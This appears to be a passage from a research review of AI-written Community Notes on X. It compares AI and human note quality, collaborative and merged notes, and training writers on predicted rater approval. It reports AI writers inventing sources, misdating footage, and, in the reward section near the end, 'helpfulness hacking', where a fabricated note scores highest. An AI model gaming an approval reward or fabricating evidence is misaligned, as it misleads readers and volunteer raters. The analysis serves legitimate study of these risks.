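Figures for September 2026 also suggest a decline in Helpful notes written by people. DiResta and colleagues found that X's six accounts running the Community Writer wrote 55% of that month's Helpful notes. If there were 100 Helpful notes a day before AI writers, 86% growth would bring the total to 186, with about 102 from X's accounts and 84 from everyone else. Some of the 84 came from other AI writers, so human output fell by at least 16%. X's accounts wrote more than 90% of the notes proposed by AI. If the remaining AI notes were rated Helpful as often as those from X's accounts, people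 wrote at least 73 of the 84, and human output fell by no more than about 27%.

AI writers of all kinds produced between 102 and 113 notes, and the total rose by 86. If human output would have stayed at 100 without AI, between three-quarters and five-sixths of the AI notes were a net addition. The share is higher if the decline in human writing that began before September 2025 would have continued, and lower if the growth over the winter would have lasted.

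AI notes could reduce human success in several ways. An AI note that arrives first may satisfy raters, who then ignore later proposals on the same post. People may also see less point in writing, though *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compared first notes on either side of the publication threshold and found no clear sign that being published encouraged writers. A general shortage of ratings seems a less likely cause, because DiResta and colleagues report that the share of notes stuck at Needs More Ratings, now 88%, has changed little in three years.

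Grok may also have drawn people away from writing notes. But it was already checking posts for users in the months before September 2025, so the starting figure should include much of its effect, unless people have come to rely on it more since.

X's data also count some automated notes as human, because they count notes as AI-written only if they come through the interface. In July 2025, according to Indicator, the most prolific contributor was a security firm that flagged phishing links automatically. Its notes appear as human work, as do notes that people draft with a chatbot.

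If an AI note displaces an equally good human note but appears hours earlier, more people see the correction, so the displacement doesn't necessarily hurt readers. The greater harm may come later, if fewer people keep writing notes and fewer are available to cover the posts that AI writers miss.

X could directly measure how often AI notes displace human ones by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many get a human note rated Helpful. This would be a small software change, because the Community Writer already submits a second note on randomly chosen posts. Miller and colleagues report no such experiment.

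## Are AI-written notes better than human ones?

The two main studies of AI-written notes disagree on the simplest measure, the share of notes that reach Helpful status. Purnell found that 18.0% of AI notes reached it, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that 13.1% of their AI writer's notes reached it, compared with 18.0% of human notes, but they still conclude that raters prefer the AI's notes. Most of the disagreement comes from which posts each study covered and how early the notes arrived.

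### A trial on the live platform

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence about each post. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It did not see any notes that others had proposed.

The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Only 814 of the posts had both AI and human notes, so the researchers repeated their main analyses on those posts alone and got similar results.

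If some raters distrust AI, the notes might have done better without X's AI label. Li and Bakker had some stake in the outcome, since they spent a month refining the AI note writer and had earlier worked with X staff on the proposal to let AI write notes. They published their code, so others can check the work.

### Why people won the raw count

AI writers have to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes stay visible for longer and in a more prominent position. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

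Under Laprevotte's formula for the penalty on notes with few ratings, a note with 51 ratings needs a mean residual of about 0.47 to pass, and one with 22 needs 0.56. A typical AI note therefore had to be rated 0.09 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make up for arriving late.

The gap mostly closes when notes have had similar exposure. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached Helpful status. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Among notes with at least ten ratings, the figures were 18.7% and 20.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

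These checks are imperfect because a note's quality may affect how many ratings it attracts, and only 190 AI notes had a human note that close in time. They suggest that timing explains most of people's lead, but they don't show that AI notes would do better than human notes posted at the same time. Raters found 1.1% of AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes.

### What raters on each side thought

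Li and Bakker's main analysis sets aside the notes' statuses and models each rating. The model allows for some raters being more generous than others and for differences between individual notes. It also lets the AI's advantage vary with the rater factor, *f*, which is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. Their estimates give:

> AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × f − 0.190 × f²

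For a rater at the centre, the advantage of AI notes is about 0.10, or ten percentage points. It is also 0.10 at a factor of −0.5 but falls to 0.01 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55 it becomes negative, which implies that strongly right-leaning raters prefer the human notes. On the left, it becomes negative only at about −1.0. The values at the extremes are less certain because the equation restricts the advantage to a smooth curve.

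A second version of the model sorts raters into three groups:

| Raters | AI notes: average share of helpful ratings | Human notes | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

Among right-leaning raters, the percentages differ by more than five points, but the model's estimate of the advantage is only about one point (0.012), small enough that there may be none. The percentages give every note equal weight, however few ratings it has, and don't adjust for differences in raters' generosity.

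Under a bridging algorithm, extra approval mainly from the left and centre raises a note's helpfulness score less than you would expect from the ratings alone.

The estimated advantage at the centre also depended on how the model handled differences between notes and posts, ranging from 0.066 to 0.104. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Raters seem to prefer this AI's notes, but only slightly.

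### The same raters for every note

The second correction runs X's scoring algorithm using only ratings from people who rated every note on a post, so an early note can no longer benefit from a larger audience. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The AI's notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was about 0.02 and statistically significant.

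Both averages are far below the 0.40 threshold, partly because each note had only about eight ratings left. With so few ratings, the penalty roughly halves a score, so hardly any notes could pass. Raters' scores led to 2.4% of the AI's notes and 1.9% of people's being rated Helpful, while 0.9% of the AI's and 1.4% of people's were rejected. Neither difference was significant. The trial shows that the AI's notes score slightly higher with the same raters, but not that X would publish more of them.

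Reading order could skew even this comparison. Someone who reads a good note first may judge the next one differently, and the researchers couldn't tell which note each rater had read first.

The paper's supplement contains a less favourable result. Li and Bakker used X's actual scores to compare each AI note with each human note on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, but in only 46.4% when every post was weighted equally to keep posts with many notes from dominating. Neither figure differs reliably from an even split, and neither is adjusted for the AI's timing disadvantage.

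### Good on vaccines, bad at jokes

The AI's advantage at the centre was largest on health and medicine, at 0.17, and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, at about 0.15. It was 0.11 on politics and elections, 0.07 on international conflicts, and 0.03 on posts about AI-generated content, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage was also larger on text-only posts (0.13) than on posts with images (0.11) or video (0.09).

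Li and Bakker suggest that the AI writer does best where authoritative sources are plentiful. That fits the result for health but not for science and technology, where the advantage was small and not significant. The ranking is uncertain because many of the estimates overlap. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, the health advantage fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant. The weak result on AI-generated content is easier to explain because the writer had no reverse image search or tool for detecting synthetic media.

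When raters found a note at least somewhat helpful, they credited the AI's notes with good sources 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for human notes. When they had objections, they called the AI's notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), but more often said they weren't needed (36.6% against 25.7%).

Purnell found the same weakness across AI writers. One rejected note gave the correct origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months. Purnell estimates that this took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time, at a minute and a half per rating.

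### Why the larger study favours AI

Purnell's study covers 423,915 notes, including 31,464 by 24 AI writers, so it is a much better guide to AI writers in general than a trial of a single AI writer. But it compares AI notes with all human notes, on whatever posts people chose, and the choice of posts makes a large difference. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's trial reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time, twice the rate Purnell found for human notes in general. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, where any note is more likely to succeed.

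Two of X's rules widen the gap further. In Purnell's data, 17.6% of human notes classified the post as not misleading, and X never gives such notes Helpful status. Excluding them raises the human success rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%. X's quotas also limit how many notes weak AI writers can submit. The two worst accounts wrote only 101 and 217 notes, while the seven largest each wrote more than 2,000, so the AI average mostly reflects the better bots.

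Raters marked AI notes helpful in 66.0% of ratings and human notes in 62.8%, a much smaller gap than the one between the two groups' rates of Helpful status.

Purnell prefers to measure quality by the "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated Helpful among those that raters have either approved or rejected. AI notes scored 88.8% on this measure and human notes 68.5%. Li and Bakker's figures work out to about 92% for AI notes and 81% for human notes, so AI scored higher in both studies. The gap is about half as large in Li and Bakker's study, where AI and people wrote on the same posts, which again suggests that the choice of posts explains part of Purnell's result.

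The measure ignores the large majority of notes, which never get a verdict. Some of those have many ratings but divide raters, so a writer could score well while producing many divisive notes. Purnell also uses the measure to project that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would become Helpful if more people rated them. That is probably too high because, although Purnell excluded notes already blocked for one-sided support, further ratings would show that some of the others are divisive too.

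At the end of the study, Purnell opposes European-style content moderation rules in the United States and wants federal law to override state AI rules that would burden AI note writers. He would keep Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and maintain funding for the government statistics that notes cite.

The study doesn't test these positions, since it doesn't compare Community Notes with a system run under European rules. The case for overriding state laws also relies on the claim that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, but Purnell says elsewhere in the study that outsiders cannot determine who operates the accounts. X itself now runs the accounts that write most AI notes.

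### Are the notes true?

Neither study checked the notes against the facts. The closest evidence is how often raters called a note incorrect. In Purnell's data, they gave this reason in 31.9% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 31.6% of those on human notes. AI notes received fewer "not helpful" ratings overall, so raters called them incorrect in about 10 of every 100 ratings, compared with 11 for human notes. Li and Bakker found no significant difference either. Raters seem to prefer AI notes for their tone and sources much more than for their accuracy.

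The AI notes do appear to cite better sources. Li and Bakker matched the links to published ratings of websites' factual reliability, and the AI's sources averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for people's. Many links had no rating, especially those to social media. A page on a reputable site may also not support the note, as the Boston draft showed.

Nobody appears to have published an audit in which experts check a representative sample of AI notes, as the JAMA study did for notes about vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite that study's 97% figure as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but the figure comes from notes written before AI writers existed. In a useful audit, the experts would not know who wrote each note. They would also check unpublished notes, because those can mislead people too.

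So far, the evidence of factual errors in AI notes comes from individual cases. CJR found one AI note that placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021" and another that called Trump a private citizen. Raters blocked both notes. The errors suggest that a model relied on its training data instead of checking current facts.

Models can also invent sources. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* follows an AI writer whose earlier version did this. The software now rejects any draft in which the model typed a web address itself, and adds only links from a real search.

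### One mistake, thirteen notes

The best-documented error is still the one by Zesty Walnut Grackle, an account that misdated the Boston "No Kings" footage. The account's operator remains unidentified, but *Anatomy of a Narrative Virus* (Guinn, 2025) reconstructs how the claim spread.

The MSNBC clip appeared on X at 12:35 p.m. on 18 October. At 2:18 p.m. a user posted a screenshot, apparently from a private chat with Grok, that attributed the footage to the Women's March of January 2017. Larger accounts repeated this, and Grok's public replies began to confirm the false date in some threads and deny it in others. Zesty Walnut Grackle submitted its first note at 4:23 p.m. and put similar notes on twelve more posts over the next 25 hours. On the evening of 19 October it changed its assessment and classed the footage as new.

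The false date was therefore circulating about two hours before the first draft note. Grok may have repeated the draft later, as fact-checkers reported, but it can't have originally got the date from there. More likely, a chatbot made the mistake, users spread it, and the AI writer turned it into something that looked like an official correction. Guinn suspects that the AI writer runs on Grok, but this is a guess, because a bot using any model could have found the same false posts by searching X.

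Contributors could screenshot each of the thirteen unapproved notes. Guinn wants X to expel anyone who posts such screenshots. That policy might have slowed the spread, but Grok would still have given users the wrong date.

Even so, Zesty Walnut Grackle led that autumn's contributors in Helpful notes, so a good overall record can hide a serious failure on breaking news.

### Evidence a bot cannot reach

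The evidence against the Boston note was available, but it was video, which doesn't suit a text search. Jacobson and Tuquero found that five local television stations had broadcast similar aerial views that day. An AI writer would have needed to find and compare the footage.

Some official websites block DiResta's election bot, which is a more basic obstacle because these sites hold the answers even to simple questions, such as when polling places close or what identification voters need.

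Rumours about something that has just happened are harder for an AI writer. A video may seem to show an election worker mishandling ballots, and only someone who knows the circumstances can explain it. If an official posts the explanation on Facebook, a person can read it but DiResta's bot may not be able to. On election day, officials may be too busy to publish anything. During the 2020 election, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA answered viral claims on a single "Rumor Control" website, which is the kind of source an AI writer would need. DiResta still approves every note before the bot submits it.

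Poynter's bot writes no note when it can't find a fact-check that addresses a post's claim. It covers only American politics and rejects most posts as off-topic. For the rest, the fact-check it finds is often about a related subject, not the claim itself. Withholding notes in these cases reduces the risk of pollution but leaves some misleading posts uncorrected.

In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI writer skipped 6.9% of the posts it retrieved because it couldn't find enough evidence. People wrote notes on 45% of the skipped posts, and 12% of the skipped posts received a human note that reached Helpful status. People wrote notes on 94% of the skipped posts about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, so they often had knowledge or tools that the AI lacked. They wrote notes on only 33% of those about politics and elections, perhaps because the evidence was hard for anyone to find.

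## Does it help to merge notes or revise them with a model?

Two designs combine the work of people and AI in a single note, rather than having them write competing notes. One merges notes that people have already written, and the other has people help revise a model's draft.

### Merging several notes into one

In 2024 an account on X announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he won re-election. Contributors proposed three notes, and all three stayed at "Needs More Ratings". One said that presidents can't cancel debt and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another linked to a report that the administration planned to remove medical debt from credit reports. The third mostly insisted that Biden wouldn't do it. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) use this example to explain that useful notes fail because some sound partisan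 and others give only part of the context. Their system combined the first two notes into one and left out the argumentative third.

It does this in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes 100 candidate summaries, using different selections of the existing notes. It also sees how contributors rated those notes and why.
2. Filters remove candidates that are argumentative or speculative, exceed 280 characters, or contain links that don't work or weren't in the original notes.
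3. A second model predicts how a random jury of past raters would vote on each candidate, and the system picks the one with the highest predicted helpfulness score.

The researchers tested the merged notes on 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right. Each person saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, each with the merged note and the best existing note in random order and without labels. Participants preferred the merged note 75.2% of the time. Their ratings averaged 0.76 for merged notes and 0.58 for existing notes on the bridging algorithm's scale from 0 to 1. They preferred the merged notes particularly for their context and sources.

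In a follow-up, 20 people compared the chosen summaries with random candidates for the same posts and preferred the chosen ones 61.5% of the time, so the selection step helps somewhat.

The 75.2% comes from a favourable set of posts. The researchers excluded posts that already had a Helpful note. They also kept only posts where their own scoring model predicted that the merged note would beat the existing ones and pass the 0.40 threshold. The system would choose posts in much the same way in practice, so the test fairly represents the notes it would submit, but it doesn't show that merging usually helps.

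When the researchers ran the participants' ratings through the bridging algorithm, the merged notes averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. The scoring model had predicted more than 0.40 for every merged note. But 0.32 is probably too low, because each merged note had only about five ratings and the algorithm limits the scores of notes with so few ratings.

### What a summary can lose or invent

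About 8% of the candidates failed the link check. Most of these had a real address that the model had cut short, and a few had one it had made up. The filters catch both errors, but they don't check whether a linked page supports the text or whether every statement came from the original notes. The prompt includes an instruction not to add facts, but an invented sentence beside a genuine link could still pass the filters.

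A merged note can also inherit a mistake. The Biden note cited the student loan ruling as evidence that a president can't cancel medical debt. That ruling interpreted a student aid law and didn't address medical debt, so the claim needed another source. The merged version's calmer tone makes the mistake harder to notice.

The system also excludes dissent, because it gives the model only notes that call the post misleading and leaves out any that explain why the post is accurate.

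Merging also has to wait until people have written notes. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) found pending notes to merge on only 265 of 488 political posts (54%), even though every post in the test had attracted a successful note. The paper's own system lists what the post and any pending notes leave unclear, searches the web for those points, and writes a new note from the results. It produced notes for 99% of the posts, and human evaluators preferred them to the successful human-written notes in 69% of comparisons. An AI judge scored a simplified version of Supernotes slightly higher than this system on how closely its claims matched those of the successful human notes (3.90 against 3.74 out of 5), but only on the posts where Supernotes had notes to merge.

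X would also have to decide who gets credit for a merged note, a question De and colleagues leave open. Contributors build their standing through published notes. Fewer people are writing notes, and using their work without rewarding it could further reduce the supply of notes.

### The life of a collaborative note

X adopted the second design, revision, for its collaborative notes. When a contributor requests one, X's software gives Grok the post, the replies, any images or video, and any existing notes. Automated checks reject drafts that aren't in English, resemble spam, have an unusual style or are rated inaccurate by a language model. The software can try up to ten times.

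Contributors can suggest changes in their own words, and the bridging algorithm can score the draft once it has five ratings. The software then decides whether to publish a new version, based on whether the story has changed, whether the suggestions are worth adopting and whether the revision would make a meaningful difference. It readily replaces a rejected note but rarely changes a Helpful one unless someone finds an error. Contributors learn whether the software accepted their suggestions. The Community Writer also revises its notes, but by repeating its research.

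Soham De, the lead author of *Supernotes*, also led the main study of collaborative notes. De and colleagues analysed the first 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used a language model to sort the suggestions by type and checked a sample by hand. They then estimated how a note's helpfulness score changed after the software adopted suggestions of each type.

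| What the suggestion does | Share of suggestions | Change in score after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a claim in the note | 40.1% | +0.085 |
| Says whether a note is needed, or cites the programme's rules | 21.4% | +0.086 |
| Asks for more context | 15.7% | No significant change |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% | No significant change |
| Edits the wording or layout | 4.1% | +0.081 |

Most of the rest expressed an opinion (6.7%) or objected to AI-written notes (4.8%). The software adopted only 1.2% of the opinions and 4% of the objections. It adopted criticism of sources most often (37.7%), followed by edits (31.3%). But better sources didn't significantly raise the score. Raters may not open the links, or the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

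The estimates of score changes come from 285 revisions, about 3% of the roughly 8,500 revisions among the 19,146 versions. The others either adopted no suggestion or had too few ratings before or after the change. An increase of 0.085 would help a note near the 0.40 threshold, but the estimates come from the small minority of notes that attracted plenty of attention.

Across all notes with several versions, the final version scored significantly higher than the first, and notes with seven or more versions improved the most. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because a score based on a few ratings is partly luck, and an unusually low one will tend to rise next time even if the text is no better. The software also replaces rejected drafts more readily than popular ones, so long chains of revisions probably tend to start from low scores. Consistent with this, notes that started lower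 gained much more. To separate real improvement from chance, X could show some raters the old version and others the new one at the same time.

### Why so few become Helpful

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to collaborative notes because every version counts as a separate note, including drafts that the software later replaced. But even if the roughly 345 Helpful versions (1.8% of 19,146) were all on different posts, only about 3% of the posts got a Helpful collaborative note.

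The most obvious cause is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version of it, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. A note needs at least five raters to get a score and effectively needs ten to become Helpful. At least half of collaborative notes therefore had almost no chance of becoming Helpful, however good they were.

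Revision makes the shortage of ratings worse because each new version starts with none. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and by the fifth version the share was 21.7%. Under Laprevotte's formula, splitting 20 ratings evenly between two versions raises the mean residual that each needs from 0.58 to 0.76. A revision has to improve the text a lot to make up for that.

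De and colleagues suggest carrying some of a note's earlier ratings over to its revised version. Ratings from people who rated both versions would show how much opinion had shifted, and the algorithm could adjust the other ratings to match. This would save a lot of effort, but some people would count as supporting a text they had never read. Carrying ratings over would be safer for small edits than for revisions that change the note's main claim.

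The raters were also more politically extreme than people who rated other notes, and more active, having rated an average of 936 notes each compared with 252. Notes improved more when suggestions came from very active raters, and less when they came from people far from the political centre. X might get more broadly acceptable notes by inviting newer and more moderate contributors to take part.

Some evidence suggests that collaborative notes reach posts that nobody else covers, which would make their low publication rates matter less. No one had proposed any other note on 76.5% of the posts. Of the posts with a Helpful collaborative note, 65.9% had no other Helpful note. This is a real but very small addition of at most about 230 posts in three months.

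Even this may overstate the benefit, because the people who could request collaborative notes were among X's best writers, and some of them might have written a note themselves without the button. On the other hand, posts that attract no other notes may be obscure or difficult, so any note might have done badly on them.

The demand on volunteers' time is less discouraging than the 1.8%. Dividing all the feedback by the 345 Helpful versions gives about 600 ratings and suggestions per Helpful version. That is about twice the figure for AI notes in Purnell's data and two-thirds of the figure for human notes, though the period was different and writing a suggestion takes longer than giving a rating. Keith Coleman told Engadget at the launch that X could offer the same cycle of suggestions to outside AI writers if the method worked well.

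### A model as critic

The roles can also be reversed, with a person writing the note and a model criticising it. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Americans to write notes on 40 political posts. GPT-4 then gave each writer feedback that either argued against the note, supported it with further arguments, or simply rephrased it. The writers had seven minutes to revise, and 1,354 other people, half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the original and revised notes.

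The researchers report that argumentative feedback produced the largest gains among writers who used it, but their supplementary results give much weaker support for this. Across all writers, including those who ignored the advice, argumentative feedback had lower odds of a better result than rephrasing, by about 47% in Democrats' ratings and 28% in Republicans'. Its extra benefit for writers who used it was not statistically significant in either group's ratings.

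The measure of "use" is also doubtful, because it is the similarity in meaning between the feedback and the revised note. If GPT-4 only rephrased a note, a writer who changed nothing would still score high. Greater similarity did predict better ratings, but perhaps only because people copied GPT-4's polished sentences. The experiment also had no group that revised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Nobody checked whether the notes became more accurate. GPT-4 also worked without web search, and a critic that can look up evidence might do better.

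### Two people instead of a model

Contributors could also get a second opinion from each other. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had 432 people write notes alone, then paired them to discuss the post in a chat and agree on a joint note. Three expert judges gave the joint notes an average of 3.4 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the individual notes. Ordinary raters' scores showed a smaller gain, which was significant only among Republicans.

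Most of the benefit disappeared when people knew their partner's party. Scores from experts rose by 0.76 points for pairs who didn't know and by 0.16 for pairs who did. Scores from ordinary raters showed no improvement for pairs who knew. Politically mixed pairs improved more than all-Republican pairs on posts from Republican accounts, but the pair's make-up made no clear difference on posts from Democratic accounts. A platform could pair people with different rating histories and keep their politics hidden.

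Everyone wrote alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain here too. The researchers also discarded notes from pairs that failed to agree. On a real platform, such pairs would use up two people's time without producing a note, and they would probably be most common on posts where a broadly acceptable note is hardest to write.

### Who controls the final wording

Raters would still decide whether to publish a note under any of these designs, but they differ in who settles the text.

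| Design | First draft | Final wording | What a dissatisfied participant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernote | Several contributors, separately | A model, with a second model choosing the version | Rate the merged note unhelpful |
| Collaborative note | A model | The same model | Suggest a change or rate the note unhelpful |
| Model feedback | One contributor | The contributor | Ignore the feedback |
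| Human pair | Each partner | Both partners together | Refuse to agree |

A contributor with the final say can ignore good advice, as some of Mohammadi and Yasseri's writers did, and a model with the final say can reject a correct objection. Suppose Grok had written a collaborative note that dated the Boston crowd footage to 2017. A contributor could have suggested the right date and linked to the local television broadcasts, but Grok would have judged the correction to its own mistake. Enough unhelpful ratings could have kept the note hidden, but they couldn't have corrected the date. The contributor could also have written a separate note, as 83% of the people who rate collaborative notes are allowed to do, but that note would have competed for the same scarce ratings.

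## Can a model stand in for the raters?

AI has made notes easy to write, but a note still effectively needs ten ratings from people to reach Helpful status. A model that predicts those ratings could save raters some work. It could filter drafts before anyone sees them, supply some of the ratings, or provide the reward for training another model to write notes.

X already filters drafted notes on a large scale. In June 2026, of the posts in the largest feed that the Community Writer had drafted notes for, it submitted nothing on 88%. X also trains one of its writing models on what raters have liked, but only people's ratings count towards a note's status.

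Predicted ratings could not settle every pending note, because an accurate model of the raters would also predict their disagreements. Singh and colleagues, who built the GitSearch note writer, collected 169,992 notes on US political posts. About 92% had no verdict, although the median note had 55 ratings and three-quarters had at least 15. Most of these notes had enough ratings to qualify for a verdict, so disagreement among raters probably kept them pending.

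### Training a writer on predicted ratings

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Li and colleagues object that the comparisons often come from a small group of people. Reinforcement learning from community feedback would use the platform's raters instead:

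1. The writing model drafts several notes on a post.
2. A reward model, trained on past ratings, predicts how different types of rater would rate each draft.
3. The software combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, much as the bridging algorithm does with real ratings.
4. Training makes the writing model more likely to produce drafts like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats.

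The reward model could predict the final score directly, but Li and colleagues prefer separate predictions for each type of rater, which let the software distinguish a draft that both sides quite like from one that only one side loves.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies the name more loosely, to a model that learns from citations which research a scientific community will value. Citations measure popularity and don't show whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of the work. Popularity is a poor guide to the quality of corrections. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied notes on the Chinese platform Weibo, where the company reviews users' submissions. The correlation between a note's quality and the likes, comments and reposts it received was only 0.068, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

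X has disclosed little about how it trains CN Grok, the Community Writer's specialised model. Miller and colleagues write that the training uses information about "what people previously found helpful" to improve the model's research, judgement and presentation. They don't mention reinforcement learning from community feedback or describe a reward. X might predict ratings for each side separately, reward Helpful status, or train on successful notes. These methods would produce different writers.

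X published CN Grok's prompt and the training code for the smaller models that select posts and delete notes. But outside developers might not be allowed to train a rival, because X forbids them to use its interface or content to train "a foundation or frontier model".

### When the reward favours the wrong draft

Suppose a post claims that officials "found" 10,000 ballots overnight. In fact the ballots came by post before the deadline, and the county logged their arrival. A writing model produces three drafts:

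- **Accurate:** The claim is false. These postal ballots arrived on time, and the county's log lists them.
- **Bland:** Counting often continues after election day, and results are not final until officials certify them.
- **Invented:** The county has corrected a typing error that briefly inflated the total. (The link leads to a real county page that mentions no such error.)

The reward model predicts the ratings of 100 simulated raters, half from each side, so the effects of viewpoint cancel out. These raters would normally give a note 0.4. Under Laprevotte's formula, the expected helpfulness score is then (average rating − 0.4) × 100 ÷ 108.97.

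| Draft | Predicted rating, side that doubts the rumour | Predicted rating, side that believes it | Expected helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bland | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Invented | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The invented draft scores highest because it gives believers an admission of error and doubters an innocent explanation. The bland draft also passes the 0.40 threshold, even though it doesn't address the accusation. Training the writer on these scores would move it away from the only draft that corrects the post.

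The fault here lies in using approval as the target, and the reward model may have predicted the ratings perfectly. Prediction errors are a separate problem, and training tends to make them worse, because a model that tries thousands of drafts will find the ones that the reward model overrates. Something similar may have happened on a small scale with Supernotes. Its chosen notes scored lower with real ratings than the scoring model had predicted, though the small number of ratings explains at least part of the gap.

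A system could also check a note's accuracy before counting approval. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of notes on health misinformation, an AI judge checks whether a note is relevant, then whether it distorts its sources, and only then whether it is helpful. The invented ballot note would fail the source check. However, a note that faithfully repeated an unreliable source could still pass, and the accurate note would still have a low score.

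### Does rewarding approval make notes less accurate?

Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling plausible evidence for almost any claim.

In other fields, approval can be a nearly useless sign of success. *GAUGE* (2026) compared people's satisfaction with customer-service conversations against an automatic check of whether the AI agent had completed the task. A panel of three people was satisfied with 40 conversations, but the agent had failed in 23 of them. That proportion was close to the failure rate across all conversations. AI raters did no better. The agent had failed in 48% to 60% of the conversations they found satisfactory.

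Unlike that panel, people who rate notes can open the links, but they may not bother. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' aversion to effort threatens the effectiveness of Community Notes. If people skip the notes that are hardest to check, or judge them by their style, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn those habits too.

The evidence from the notes themselves is more reassuring. Singh and colleagues asked two evaluators to check four notes on each of 100 political posts. Human notes that had reached Helpful status scored 0.94 out of 1 for factual accuracy and 0.87 for whether their sources supported them. GitSearch's AI-written notes scored 0.99 and 0.91, and the evaluators also found them more helpful. This suggests that AI-written notes can be popular without being less accurate. However, only one evaluator checked each post, and GitSearch had the advantage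 of searching the web long after the posts appeared.

GitSearch also wasn't trained on raters' approval. Like the AI writer that Li and Bakker tested on X, it prompts general-purpose models, so neither study shows what happens when a model is trained with approval as the reward. X could find out fairly easily, because the Community Writer already submits notes by both CN Grok and the general model Grok 4.20 on some posts. Experts could check both notes without knowing which model wrote which. The models have different prompts, so this wouldn't fully isolate the effect of training, but it would show whether the specialised model makes more factual errors.

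### Will every note sound the same?

Li and colleagues also expect that maximising only the predicted score would lead a writer to settle on one safe, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding new ways of framing or researching a claim, with human notes as examples.

So far, the evidence for this is indirect. X's automated checks reject drafts of collaborative notes that have an unusual style. One of the Community Writer's filters compares each draft with its own recent successes and failures, because X releases the results of other people's notes only after 48 hours. Both the checks and the filter favour notes that resemble earlier ones. The Community Writer now produces about half of all Helpful notes, so anyone who trains on recent successes will largely be training on its style.

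Using an AI judge's scores as the training reward could make notes blander than people want. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with people and found that people gave more credit to creative and engaging answers. But those were chatbot answers, which people often read for fun, and a dull correction may work well. Uniformity would do more harm if every note also relied on the same few sources and missed the same evidence.

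### How closely do models match human raters?

Singh and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's helpfulness scores with human ratings of the same 300 notes and found a rank correlation of 0.449. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.376. Ignoring ties, this means the model's scores and the human ratings put a pair of notes in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

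Human evaluators preferred GitSearch's notes to those from a simplified version of Supernotes in 81% of comparisons. On posts where both systems could write a note, the AI judge gave them average helpfulness scores of 3.22 and 3.13 out of 5, which was not a significant difference. The judge had no web access and scored each note beside a successful human note on the same post, while the human ratings did not depend on that reference note. This may be why the judge missed the difference. Singh and colleagues think that it undervalued notes that made the same correction with different wording and evidence.

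People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can match one person. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 people rated 900 answers. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.583 against 0.320). These figures measure something different from GitSearch's 0.449, but they suggest that variation among people causes part of GitSearch's shortfall.

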